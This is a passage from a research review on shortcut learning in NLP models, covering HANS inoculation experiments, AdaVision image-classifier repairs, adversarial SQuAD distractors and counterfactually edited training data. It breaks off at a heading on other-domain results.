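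For NLI, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of removing counterexamples in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They found 727 pairs in MNLI that contradict the overlap rule, more than the 261 McCoy and colleagues found, presumably because the two groups matched words differently. They then deleted non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell until most pretrained models did little better than chance, whereas deleting the same number of random examples caused no such drop. A BERT model without pretraining scored about 50% on HANS even when trained on all the counterexamples.

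These results support a specific version of the hopeful view, in which a model needs both pretraining and counterexamples, and pretraining lets it learn more from a few counterexamples. They also make Min and colleagues' transfer result harder to interpret. The swapped pairs contained only one construction, but MNLI already had counterexamples of other kinds. Adding the swaps may have led BERT to learn more from those existing counterexamples, so its success on relative clauses may not be transfer from the swaps alone. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data.

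If the existing data already contains enough counterexamples for BERT to learn from, weakening the shortcut during training should help even without new ones. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this by training BERT together with a model of the shortcuts their search had found, so that BERT gained less from learning the same shortcuts. Accuracy on the invalid lexical overlap cases rose from about 10% to an average of 54% over three runs. The standard deviation was 19 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

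*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) suggests that general guidance about the task, written in ordinary language, can also serve as a corrective training signal. It raised accuracy on HANS, mainly on the non-entailment cases, for Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI. Larger pretrained models may also need less correction. Bhargava and colleagues' large RoBERTa model scored 80% to 82% on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI.

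One reason transfer might reach some constructions and miss others may be that only some share components inside the model. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, copied internal signals from a model's processing of one sentence into its processing of a nearly identical one and measured how the predicted next word changed. In Pythia and Gemma 3 models, they found that the same few components handled all seven constructions they studied in which a word such as "who" fills a later gap, including relative clauses and embedded questions. They found no such shared mechanism for the conditions that allow words like "any" and "ever". Training that affects a shared component could plausibly change several constructions at once, though Kumon and Yanaka did not study corrective training for NLI.

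### Fixing failures in an image classifier

Researchers in image classification have also tested repairs on data that they had not built around the failures they were fixing. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that helps people find groups of images on which a model fails. A user describes a group in words, the tool retrieves matching images from a collection of 5 billion, and the user marks the model's mistakes. The tool then looks for more images like the failures. For example, users found that a large classifier called ViT-H/14 often labeled bananas on a kitchen countertop "microwave", apparently because it associated countertops with microwaves.

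To fix such failures, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 groups. The groups covered six classes: bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on 600 generic images of those classes from the same collection. The table gives accuracy before and after, averaged over three runs for each kind of fine-tuning. ImageNet is the classifier's original dataset, and the OOD tests use five variants of it, including sketches and unusual photographs.

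| Test images | Before | After generic images | After AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the 30 groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same groups, from Google image search | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other failures in the six classes | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| OOD sets, six classes | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| OOD sets, all classes | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

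The model improved on the OOD sets without losing accuracy on ImageNet, but only part of the gain came from targeting its failures. In the six classes, OOD accuracy rose by 6.0 points with AdaVision images and by 4.1 points with the generic control images, so about two thirds of the gain would have come from any extra images of those classes. On one of the five sets, ImageNet V2, the generic images helped more (71.7% against 69.4%). Across all classes, the advantage of AdaVision images was only 0.2 points.

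The row for other failures is stronger evidence of a repair. It covers 12 groups absent from the fine-tuning data, such as curling brooms on ice, lemons with a smiley face drawn on them, and lace sandals. Fine-tuning on AdaVision images raised accuracy on these groups by 13.7 points, compared with 4.6 for generic images. To check whether the model was just predicting the six classes more often regardless of the image, Gao and colleagues tested it on 19 groups of similar-looking images from other classes, such as microwaves in kitchens. Accuracy on those groups did not fall.

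These results show that fixing known failures can also help with unfamiliar ones in the same classes. Because the failures users found also included difficult images and objects the model had learned poorly, the results don't establish that it stopped relying on particular shortcuts. Gao and colleagues tested only six classes and one round of corrections, and they warn that smaller models may lose more of their performance on the original task.

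## The case that a small dose only patches the tested cases

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, object that inoculation by fine-tuning can't show whether a model has learned a kind of inference or only the regularities of one challenge set, because the fine-tuning and test examples come from the same source. Liu and colleagues had already encountered this problem in their numerical set. To find a general way to detect it, Rozen and colleagues built challenge data in which they could change one property, such as sentence complexity or the size of the numbers, between training and testing while keeping the rest the same.

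### Sentences from templates

The experiments covered two kinds of inference, dative alternation and numerical reasoning. Dative alternation is the switch between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", which mean the same thing. Numerical reasoning here means comparing quantities. For example, if there are 3 apples on a table, then there are more than 2.

For each kind, the researchers picked premises from MNLI and replaced at least four phrases in each with blanks. For example, "Even our noble Saudi allies aren't willing to lend us their air bases" became a template with the verb "lend" and four blanks. Crowdworkers filled each blank in six ways, using phrases at most one word longer or shorter than the original. Combining these phrases gave hundreds of premises with the same structure, such as "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land".

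A program then wrote the hypotheses. The premise about Italy entails that the allies have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, and that they have promised to lend some of their land. If the program instead deletes the mention of land, the hypothesis becomes that the allies "have promised to lend Italy". That would make Italy the thing being lent, so the label is contradiction. There are no neutral dative pairs. In the numerical pairs, the program changed the number, the phrase before it ("more than", "less than" or nothing), or both, and worked out the label from the two quantities.

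Rozen and colleagues generated about 91,000 dative pairs from 28 templates and 602,000 numerical pairs from 30. They sorted the templates by complexity. Simple templates had fewer than 16 words. Complex ones had more than 25, and the dative verb or the number sat deeper in the sentence's grammatical structure. They could then train on simple sentences and test on complex ones, or use the same templates for both and change only the main verb or the range of numbers.

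### Dative sentences: new verbs and new structures

Before inoculation, a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI got 99.9% of the dative entailments right but only about 2% of the contradictions. The word-overlap rule would produce this result, since the premise contains nearly every word of the hypothesis whichever label is correct.

Rozen and colleagues first ran the ordinary inoculation test. The training and test sets shared no templates, but both included all levels of complexity. Fine-tuning on up to 4,000 pairs raised accuracy on the contradictions to about 90% and lowered accuracy on MNLI by about 2%. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, the only problem was that MNLI contained too few sentences of this kind.

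The controlled tests mostly support that diagnosis, with one condition. Accuracy stayed about the same when the test sentences had a main verb absent from the fine-tuning data. This was not a hard test, because the templates were familiar, but it does show that the model hadn't tied the inference to particular verbs. Sentence complexity mattered more. Models did well on simple sentences whatever they had trained on, but on complex sentences, models trained on simple ones did worse than models trained on complex ones. Rozen and colleagues infer that BERT doesn't learn the alternation separately from how to find who gives what to whom in a long sentence. A corrective sample for this problem should therefore include complex sentences but doesn't need to cover many verbs.

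### Numbers outside the training range

BERT also failed the numerical pairs at first, getting 50% of the entailments, 55% of the contradictions and 2% of the neutral pairs right. In the ordinary inoculation test, with numbers from 2 to 999 in both training and test sets, it seemed to learn the task after about 10,000 examples and was nearly perfect after 100,000. Its accuracy on MNLI fell by up to 6.5%.

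Rozen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges with the same templates. Accuracy was high on new examples in the training range. It was still below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299 after 20,000 examples, and seemed to have stopped improving. Results on numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 were much the same as those on 200 to 299.

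Even a score just under 70% probably overstates how well the model compared unfamiliar numbers, because the wording rules out some labels. If both sentences contain "more than", the pair can be entailment or neutral but not contradiction. Every other combination of phrases also leaves at most two possible labels. A model that learned these combinations and always chose the most common label for each would be right at least half the time without using the numbers.

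Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT mostly memorized which number is larger in each pair. That would have been easy here, since the numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, and 20,000 examples would repeat each pair about 50 times. Memorization is a less likely explanation of the near-perfect score on the ordinary test. If the researchers sampled evenly from 2 to 999, there were almost a million possible pairs, far more than 100,000 training examples could cover. The model may instead have learned the rough size of each number it saw. It could then compare familiar numbers in new pairs and still fail on numbers it had never seen.

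Sentence complexity, which mattered for datives, made little difference here. After 3,000 examples, results on sentences more complex than the training data differed by at most 3.2% from results on simpler ones. Rozen and colleagues think this is because the model only needs to use a short phrase such as "more than 7", wherever it occurs in the sentence. So the property that a corrective sample needs to vary depends on the inference, and a single held-out test wouldn't identify it.

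### Two diagnoses from the same data

The numerical gap closed in the ordinary test. By the standard criteria, Rozen and colleagues read this as a sign that MNLI lacked number examples and that BERT could do the task. After testing on new number ranges, they concluded instead that the model had an inherent weakness. A developer who trusted the first result would add some number examples to the training data and expect the model to handle a range that the examples didn't include.

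The reversal is a little less clean than Rozen and colleagues present it. Liu and colleagues also treat a loss of original accuracy as a sign that something is wrong, and 6.5% is a considerable loss. They stopped at 1,000 challenge examples, whereas BERT needed about 10,000 in the later experiment. At the original doses, the standard test might have indicated a weak model from the start. But Rozen and colleagues used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷, almost 30 times smaller than the lowest rate people usually choose for BERT. Each example therefore changed the model very little, which makes their experiment a poor guide to how many examples BERT needs. The comparison between number ranges doesn't have this problem, because the same fine-tuned model did well on one range and badly on the others.

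### Withholding parts of HANS

McCoy and colleagues ran similar tests for the word-overlap rule. They generated 30,000 new examples from all 30 HANS templates and added them to MNLI, which made the training set about 8% larger. After retraining on this set, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. But a model that had memorized how to label each of the 30 templates would also score 100% on HANS.

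"Right for the Wrong Reasons", the paper that introduced HANS, tests whether the added data helps only on the cases it covers. HANS has 30 kinds of inference, 15 valid and 15 invalid. BERT was retrained five times, each time with six kinds left out of the added data, and then tested on those six. On the invalid kinds, its average accuracy rose from 12% after training on MNLI alone to 56% in these tests. On the valid kinds, it fell from 98% to 73%. Averaged over both, accuracy rose only from 55% to 64%, so much of the apparent gain comes from the model answering non-entailment more often.

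The averages hide large differences between constructions. For each construction in the table, the researchers withheld both the valid and the invalid version, so the model had no corrective examples of either.

| Withheld construction | Invalid, MNLI only | Invalid, retrained | Valid, MNLI only | Valid, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clauses | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
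| Adverbs ("probably", "certainly") | 8% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Clause after a verb ("said that", "remembered that") | 22% | 98% | 99% | 43% |
| Clause after "unless" or "because" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Main clause beside "unless" or "although" | 0% | 17% | 100% | 97% |

The gains in the first three rows look like a repair. "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail that the artists saw the authors, while a similar sentence with "certainly" does. The retrained model usually told the two apart, even though it had seen no corrective examples of either. These gains are consistent with a later finding by Min and colleagues that training on swapped subjects and objects transferred to relative clauses.

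In the row for "unless" and "because", by contrast, the retrained model labeled nearly all such clauses as not entailed. That was correct for "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", but wrong for a sentence beginning "Because the banker ran", which does entail that the banker ran. Retraining removed a distinction that the original model had partly made.

Results on passive sentences show how corrective data can create a new shortcut. McCoy and colleagues withheld valid passives from the added data in one run and invalid passives in another, so the added passives in each run had only one label. The model accepted every invalid passive in the test when the added ones were all valid, and rejected every valid passive when they were all invalid. The researchers suggest that in the second case the model had learned to label all sentences with a passive premise the same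 way, a rule that fits all the added examples.

McCoy and colleagues report one figure for each condition, but repeated runs of BERT can differ by as much as 50 points on some HANS cases. A change from 0% to 17% could therefore be due to chance, although the larger changes are harder to explain by chance.

McCoy and colleagues also tested the version of BERT trained on all 30 templates on other researchers' comparative sentences about nasty animals. Where the overlap rule fails, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Where the rule gives the right answer, accuracy stayed at 100% for both lengths, so the gain here did not come from a general preference for non-entailment. They think the short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short. Rozen and colleagues' dative results fit this explanation, since training on simple sentences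 also carried over less well to complex ones.

### Withheld behaviours in other tasks

Two later studies used the same approach outside NLI. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on part of HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detectors. The cases cover 29 behaviours, grouped into 11 broader classes. One behaviour in the negation class is recognizing that a negated hateful statement is not hateful.

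After fine-tuning, the model improved on behaviours and targeted groups that the researchers had withheld from training. It improved more on the groups, probably because HateCheck uses the same templates for every group, changing only the name. When the researchers withheld a whole class, accuracy fell slightly, though not significantly. Performance on ordinary tweets also dropped. The model seems to have learned from closely related cases without becoming better at detecting hate speech in general.

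*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), by the same two researchers, extended this to sentiment analysis, reading comprehension, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers used tens of thousands of test-suite examples for each task. They fine-tuned models on the original data and then on the suite alone, as in inoculation. For reading comprehension, the share of SQuAD questions that the model answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. When they trained on a mixture of SQuAD and the suite instead, the share was 85.5%.

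The mixture is a fairer test of transfer because the model still does its original task. The table combines the share of test cases passed and performance on the original test set into one score, their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either is low.

| Task | No suite data in training | Behaviours seen in training | Withheld behaviours | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
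| Matching questions | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

All three tasks improve by around 20 points on behaviours seen in training. On withheld behaviours, sentiment keeps most of its gain, question matching keeps a little, and reading comprehension ends slightly below where it began. Withheld classes are even harder. The objection that inoculation only patches the tested cases therefore applies much more to some tasks than to others, and scores on seen behaviours don't predict which tasks those are.

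### Moving the distracting sentence

Jia and Liang found an especially clear failure in 2017, before inoculation by fine-tuning had a name. They retrained BiDAF, the reading comprehension model, from scratch on the SQuAD training data plus a copy of each example with a misleading sentence added to the end of the paragraph. They tested it on the harder version of their challenge set, which uses whichever of several misleading sentences produces the worst answer. The model's F1 score on that set rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary paragraphs fell only from 75.8 to 75.1.

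Jia and Liang then changed the test in two superficial ways. They moved the misleading sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person's name. The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, and a model trained only on the original data scored 34.3. Almost the whole gain disappeared, although neither change would much affect a reader who could recognize an irrelevant sentence. They concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

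### Whether narrow data is to blame

These models failed despite many corrective examples. Jia and Liang added one for every training example, McCoy and colleagues added tens of thousands, and Rozen and colleagues' model still failed on new number ranges after 20,000. In each case, the added data kept something fixed, such as the position of the misleading sentence or the label of every passive sentence. A defender of corrective data can reply that better-designed examples would have repaired the models.

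Wang and Bansal (2018) tested this reply on a stronger version of BiDAF in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. In two conditions, 20% of the training examples contained misleading sentences. One condition used Jia and Liang's method, which always puts the misleading sentence last and uses a fixed fake answer for each answer type. The other put the sentence in a random position and drew fake answers from all of SQuAD. The table shows F1 scores.

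| Added training examples | Ordinary SQuAD | Misleading sentence last | Sentence first | Sentence first, other fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| Jia and Liang's method | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| Varied | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

With the same share of added examples, the varied data nearly eliminated the failure. The middle row also separates the effects of two changes that Jia and Liang had made together. Moving the sentence lowered the model's score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5, so position was a much more important cue than the fake answers.

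But the last row is not quite evidence of a repair, because random placement sometimes puts the misleading sentence first, so the model had already seen the situation the test was meant to introduce. A version that Wang and Bansal trained with the sentence only in the middle of the paragraph is a better test. It scored 74.7 when the sentence came last and 74.3 when it came first, positions it had not been trained on. A version trained with the sentence only at the beginning scored 79.8 there but 60.2 when the sentence came last.

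So the added data had to avoid giving the model an easy new rule, but it didn't have to include every test position. Wang and Bansal's analysis suggests that the middle worked because paragraphs vary in length. The middle therefore isn't a fixed number of sentences from either end, and a model can't exploit it as simply as it can learn to skip the last sentence.

The model trained on varied data still scored 6.5 points lower on paragraphs ending with a misleading sentence than on ordinary ones. Giving it information about synonyms and antonyms recovered about 2 of those points. It is unclear how far the repair extends, because all the misleading sentences came from essentially the same procedure of altering the question and inserting a fake answer, and Wang and Bansal did not test the model on a different kind of distraction. They also added more than 20,000 examples, so the experiment shows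 that variety matters at that scale but not that a few hundred varied examples would be enough.

The reply also weakens Rozen and colleagues' conclusion that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers. In the test on new ranges, the model had trained on only 20 different numbers, all with two digits. To tell whether the model or the narrow data was responsible for the failure, they would have had to train on several ranges of different sizes and test on a withheld one, which they did not do. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test of generalization is fair only if the training data is sufficient to support the generalization it requires. They built artificial NLI datasets that provably meet this condition. Standard neural models still failed to generalize in the required ways, and even models designed for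 the task did not solve it perfectly.

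## The case for teaching with edited pairs

Corrective data can fail when it keeps something constant that a model can exploit, and a designer can't easily foresee what that will be. The edited pairs that Kaushik and colleagues collected need less foresight, because an editor only has to revise the text enough to change its label and leave the rest alone.

### Spurious associations and confounding

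Suppose a classifier learns from film reviews that "excellent" and "romantic" both go with positive reviews. Both words help it predict the label, so ordinary statistical learning gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Kaushik and colleagues argue that the difference is causal. They call an association spurious if it comes from confounding, where a common cause links two things that don't affect each other. If low-budget studios make many horror films and many bad films, "horror" will predict a negative review, even though the genre doesn't make the review negative.

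Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone distinguishes the two kinds of association. Replacing "excellent" with "awful" can make a positive review negative, whereas replacing "romance" with "horror" leaves the reviewer's opinion unchanged. The distinction matters for new data. Reviews of kitchen appliances, for example, don't have film genres but still use words like "excellent" and "awful". Researchers call a feature spurious if its relation to the label can change in new data, as genre's can, and robust if that relation stays the same.

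A worker who edits a negative horror review to make it positive should leave the word "horror" in place, which breaks the word's link with negative reviews. This argument assumes that editors change only what the label depends on. Kaushik and colleagues first made the argument informally, without a mathematical model of how texts and labels arise.

### Collecting the edits

The researchers recruited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. They asked the workers to make few changes and no unnecessary ones.

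For sentiment, the researchers took 2,500 reviews from the film site IMDb, half positive and half negative, after excluding the longest fifth. Two workers revised each review. The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the others, the researchers picked one revision at random, which gave them 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

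The NLI pairs came from SNLI, a dataset whose premises are photo captions. Some workers revised only the hypothesis, and others revised only the premise. Each group edited every seed example to fit each of the two other labels, which produced four edited versions per example. Three different workers checked the label of each edited pair, and the researchers settled disagreements themselves. They kept a seed example only if all four versions were valid, and discarded about 9% of the data. This left 6,664 edited training pairs, half with a new premise and half with a new hypothesis.

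| Task | Unchanged part | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review | Rest of the review | "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", 3 stars (negative) | "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie", 8 stars (positive) |
| NLI, new hypothesis | "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" | "The man has no glasses" (contradiction) | "The man wears glasses" (entailment) |
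| NLI, new premise | "He is fishing" | "An Indian man standing on the bank of a river" (neutral) | The man stands there "with only a camera" (contradiction) |

In pilot studies, workers spent about five minutes on each review and four on each NLI sentence. They earned $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, and the whole collection cost $10,778. This cost matters for the later question of whether edits are worth more than the same number of new examples.

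Two workers who revised the same review often changed different words. Their changes overlapped by about 26% on average, and the overlap fell from 42% in the shortest reviews to 16% in the longest. A long review expresses an opinion in many places, and apparently there are many ways to reverse it. The edits therefore don't identify a single set of words that determines the label, and some words that carry the opinion may remain in both versions.

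### Results on film reviews

The table shows accuracy on the 488 original test reviews and on their edited versions. The SVM is a linear classifier that gives each word a weight and ignores word order. The Bi-LSTM is a neural network that reads a text in both directions and was not pretrained.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
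|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 81.7% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

(For the Bi-LSTM trained on both kinds, the paper gives 81.7% in its introduction and 81.5% in its results.)

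The Bi-LSTM trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones. Adding the edited reviews to its training data raised that accuracy by 36 points, compared with 4 points from adding the same number of original reviews. With the edits added, the SVM and BERT scored 1 to 2 points lower on original reviews than they did when trained on 3,400 originals. BERT had much less room to improve on the edited reviews because it already scored 82.2% on them. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining had exposed it to text in which the spurious patterns didn't hold.

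The SVM's weights show which words it relied on. When trained on either the original or the edited reviews alone, it gave large positive weights to words such as "romantic", "my" and "has", and large negative weights to "horror", "script" and "minutes". These associations largely disappeared when it was trained on both versions together, as the causal argument predicts.

The researchers also tested whether the text that editors had left alone contained clues to a review's label. They deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained models on what remained, which should fit either label. On complete test reviews, the SVM reached 57.8% accuracy and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, so the remaining text contained some clues. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing.

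A small set of edited reviews also helped some models that had much more ordinary data. Adding the 1,700 edited reviews to 19,000 originals raised accuracy on edited reviews from 68.0% to 79.5% for the Bi-LSTM and from 88.3% to 93.9% for BERT, without lowering accuracy on originals. But Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, rose only from 42.8% to 48.4%, still below chance.

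### Results on sentence pairs

The most informative NLI comparison is between two BERT models, each trained on about 8,300 pairs. One was trained on 1,670 original pairs and their edited versions, and the other only on original SNLI pairs.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | New premise | New hypothesis | All edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% | 49.6% |
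| 8,300 mixed | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% | 64.3% |

A model trained on the mixed data scored 11.7 points higher on edited pairs and 4.3 points lower on original ones than a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. It also scored slightly higher on edited pairs than a model trained on 500,000 ordinary examples, about 60 times as many. The drop on original pairs is understandable, since the mixed data covers only 1,670 seed examples.

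Most of the gain came from pairs with a new premise, where accuracy rose by 20 points. On pairs with a new hypothesis it rose by only 3.5, and the model trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs did better. A likely reason is that many SNLI shortcuts are in the hypothesis. Workers who wrote the original hypotheses often used words such as "nobody" for contradictions, and a worker writing a new hypothesis for a given label can do the same. If only the premise changes, the same hypothesis needs a different label, so a shortcut based on its wording fails.

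Kaushik and colleagues checked this with a Bi-LSTM that saw only hypotheses. It should do no better than guessing, because the label depends on both sentences. After training on 500,000 ordinary hypotheses, it labeled 69.0% of the original pairs correctly. After training on the mixed data, it got 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. Part of this drop comes from having less data. Training on 8,300 ordinary hypotheses, the same number as in the mixed data, gave 60.2%, so the difference at equal size is 16.2 percentage points.

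Accuracy falls because of how the dataset is designed. Each seed example has five versions, three of which share a hypothesis but have different labels. A model that ignores the premise gives all three the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. If it is right on 69% of the originals, it should be right on about (100 − 69) / 2 = 15.5% of the pairs with a new premise. The measured figure was 15.4%.

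The check shows that hypothesis shortcuts are less useful in the mixed data, but it doesn't show that a model reading both sentences has stopped using them. The BERT results are more direct evidence of that. After training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, BERT scored 33 points lower on pairs with a new premise than on the originals. After training on the mixed data, the difference was 9 points.

### Edited test examples resemble the training edits

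The edited test examples come from the same collection as the training edits, with the same instructions and the same kinds of seed examples. The model may therefore have learned the editors' habits along with the task, so a high score on these examples is weak evidence of repair, much like a high score on the held-out part of a challenge set.

The NLI edits may show some such habits. "Alone" is among the words that workers most often added to a premise to turn a neutral pair into a contradiction, and "near" and "tall" are among those they added to make an entailment neutral. A model could learn these words as new shortcuts that also work on edited test pairs. With reviews, a model could also recognize edited text and apply separate rules to it. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited text from originals, it was right 77.3% of the time on reviews, where guessing would give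 50%, but it could hardly tell them apart on NLI pairs.

Later work on machine-written edits has the same problem. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) had a language model rewrite SNLI premises while keeping hypotheses that contained suspicious phrases such as "nobody is". After training on a mixture of these and ordinary pairs, a small ELECTRA model labeled both versions of a test pair correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. But the same process had also produced the test pairs. In one published example, the language model turned a neutral pair into a contradiction by adding "alone" to the premise, as the human editors often had.

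Testing on edits from a different process avoids some of this. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) compared sentiment models trained on human edits with models trained on machine-written ones. Models trained on human edits did better on human-edited tests, which the study suggests may be because the training and test edits were similar, but models trained on machine-written edits did better on most tests from other domains. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) still uses the human-edited SNLI pairs as an out-of-distribution test for models trained on edits by language models.

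### A linear model of why editing might work

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a simple linear model to ask when a classifier would rely on a spurious feature at all. A hidden variable z influences two features of a text. One of them, x₁, determines the label y, like the words that express an opinion. The other, x₂, does not, like genre:

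x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃

Here a, b and c are constants, and the u terms are independent random variation. An ordinary linear regression that predicts y from both features gives x₁ a weight of a and x₂ a weight of zero. Genre is correlated with the label, but it does not improve the prediction once x₁ is known.

This changes if the regression has only a noisy measurement of x₁. Genre then gives some extra information about z, and through z about the true value of x₁, so x₂ gets a weight too. If all three constants and all the variances are 1, and the added noise has variance v, the two weights are

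weight on x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2v)

weight on x₂ = v / (3 + 2v).

Without noise, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. They are 0.6 and 0.2 when v is 1, and equal when v is 3. With extreme noise, the weight on x₁ approaches 0 and the predictions depend only on genre. Noise on x₂ shifts weight back toward x₁. If v is 1 and x₂ also has noise of variance 1, the weight on x₂ falls from 0.2 to 0.125 and the weight on x₁ rises from 0.6 to 0.625.

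Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents the meaning of words imperfectly, and that this has an effect similar to measurement noise, although words aren't literally noisy measurements. An editor who sets x₁ without regard to z breaks the link between genre and the label. The weight on genre then falls to zero, even if the measurement of x₁ is still noisy.

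They also consider the reverse case, where the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes what they write. Here a model gives genre some weight even without measurement noise, because the wording only partly reveals the opinion. Editing amounts to changing the opinion and working out how the same review would then have read, which again removes the link between genre and the label.

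Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to large language models, but they edit the shortcut instead of the label, and they do it after training. If the task is to predict a person's occupation from a biography, for example, another model rewrites the names and pronouns, and the method averages the predictions over the versions. This needs no retraining, but someone has to know the shortcut beforehand.

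### Adding noise to edited and unedited words

If the edited words in real text correspond to x₁ in the linear model, replacing them with random words should make a classifier rely more on spurious features and do worse in other domains. Replacing unedited words should lower accuracy on film reviews but do less harm in other domains, or even help. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues call the analysis speculative and note that a spurious association may still hold in a similar domain; for example, genre might predict opinions of both books and audiobooks.

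To test the prediction, they took the 1,700 original training reviews and used the edits only to mark which words a worker had changed. They then replaced a growing share of either the marked or the unmarked words with random ones, trained models on the altered reviews, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows accuracy with no noise and after replacing all the marked or all the unmarked words.

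| Test data | SVM, no noise | SVM, edited words replaced | SVM, unedited words replaced | BERT, no noise | BERT, edited words replaced | BERT, unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 87.8% | 76.7% | 78.0% | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| Edited reviews | 51.8% | 17.1% | 74.3% | 82.2% | 31.8% | 81.0% |
| Amazon | 73.2% | 46.5% | 76.9% | 76.2% | 56.1% | 61.8% |
| Tweets | 62.5% | 50.1% | 66.4% | 76.4% | 52.6% | 58.7% |
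| Yelp | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% | 83.7% | 52.3% | 70.1% |

The SVM behaved much as predicted. With the edited words replaced, it still classified most original film reviews correctly but was at or below chance in the other domains. It scored only 17.1% on edited reviews because it had learned to rely on words that editors leave alone and therefore usually gave an edited review its old label. Replacing the unedited words instead improved its accuracy on all three other domains. The size of the drop on original reviews is less certain, because the same paper elsewhere gives 80.0% instead of 87.8% for an SVM trained on these reviews without noise.

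BERT's results match the prediction only in part. Replacing 10% of the unedited words raised its accuracy slightly on Amazon and Yelp but not on tweets. Replacing all of them lowered its accuracy on every test. Most words in a review are unedited, so replacing them all left BERT to learn from a few meaningful words among random ones. Even so, replacing the edited words lowered accuracy more in every other domain, although there were fewer of them.

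The pattern depended on human judgment about which words mattered. When the researchers instead chose words by attention, the weight a network gives each word, the SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell to 75.9% after they replaced the chosen words and to 74.4% after they replaced the others. Choosing words with another automatic measure didn't produce the predicted pattern either.

The NLI version of the experiment is harder to interpret. It used only sentence pairs in which people had highlighted at least ten words as reasons for the label. Replacing the highlighted words lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 22 to 25 points, and replacing the other words lowered it by about 5 points rather than improving it. But the highlighted words often far outnumbered the others, so replacing them also destroyed more of the text.

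All the training examples in these experiments kept their original labels. The results support the claim that editors change words that matter across domains, but the experiments didn't test whether training on the edited versions repairs a shortcut.

### Results on products, tweets and restaurants

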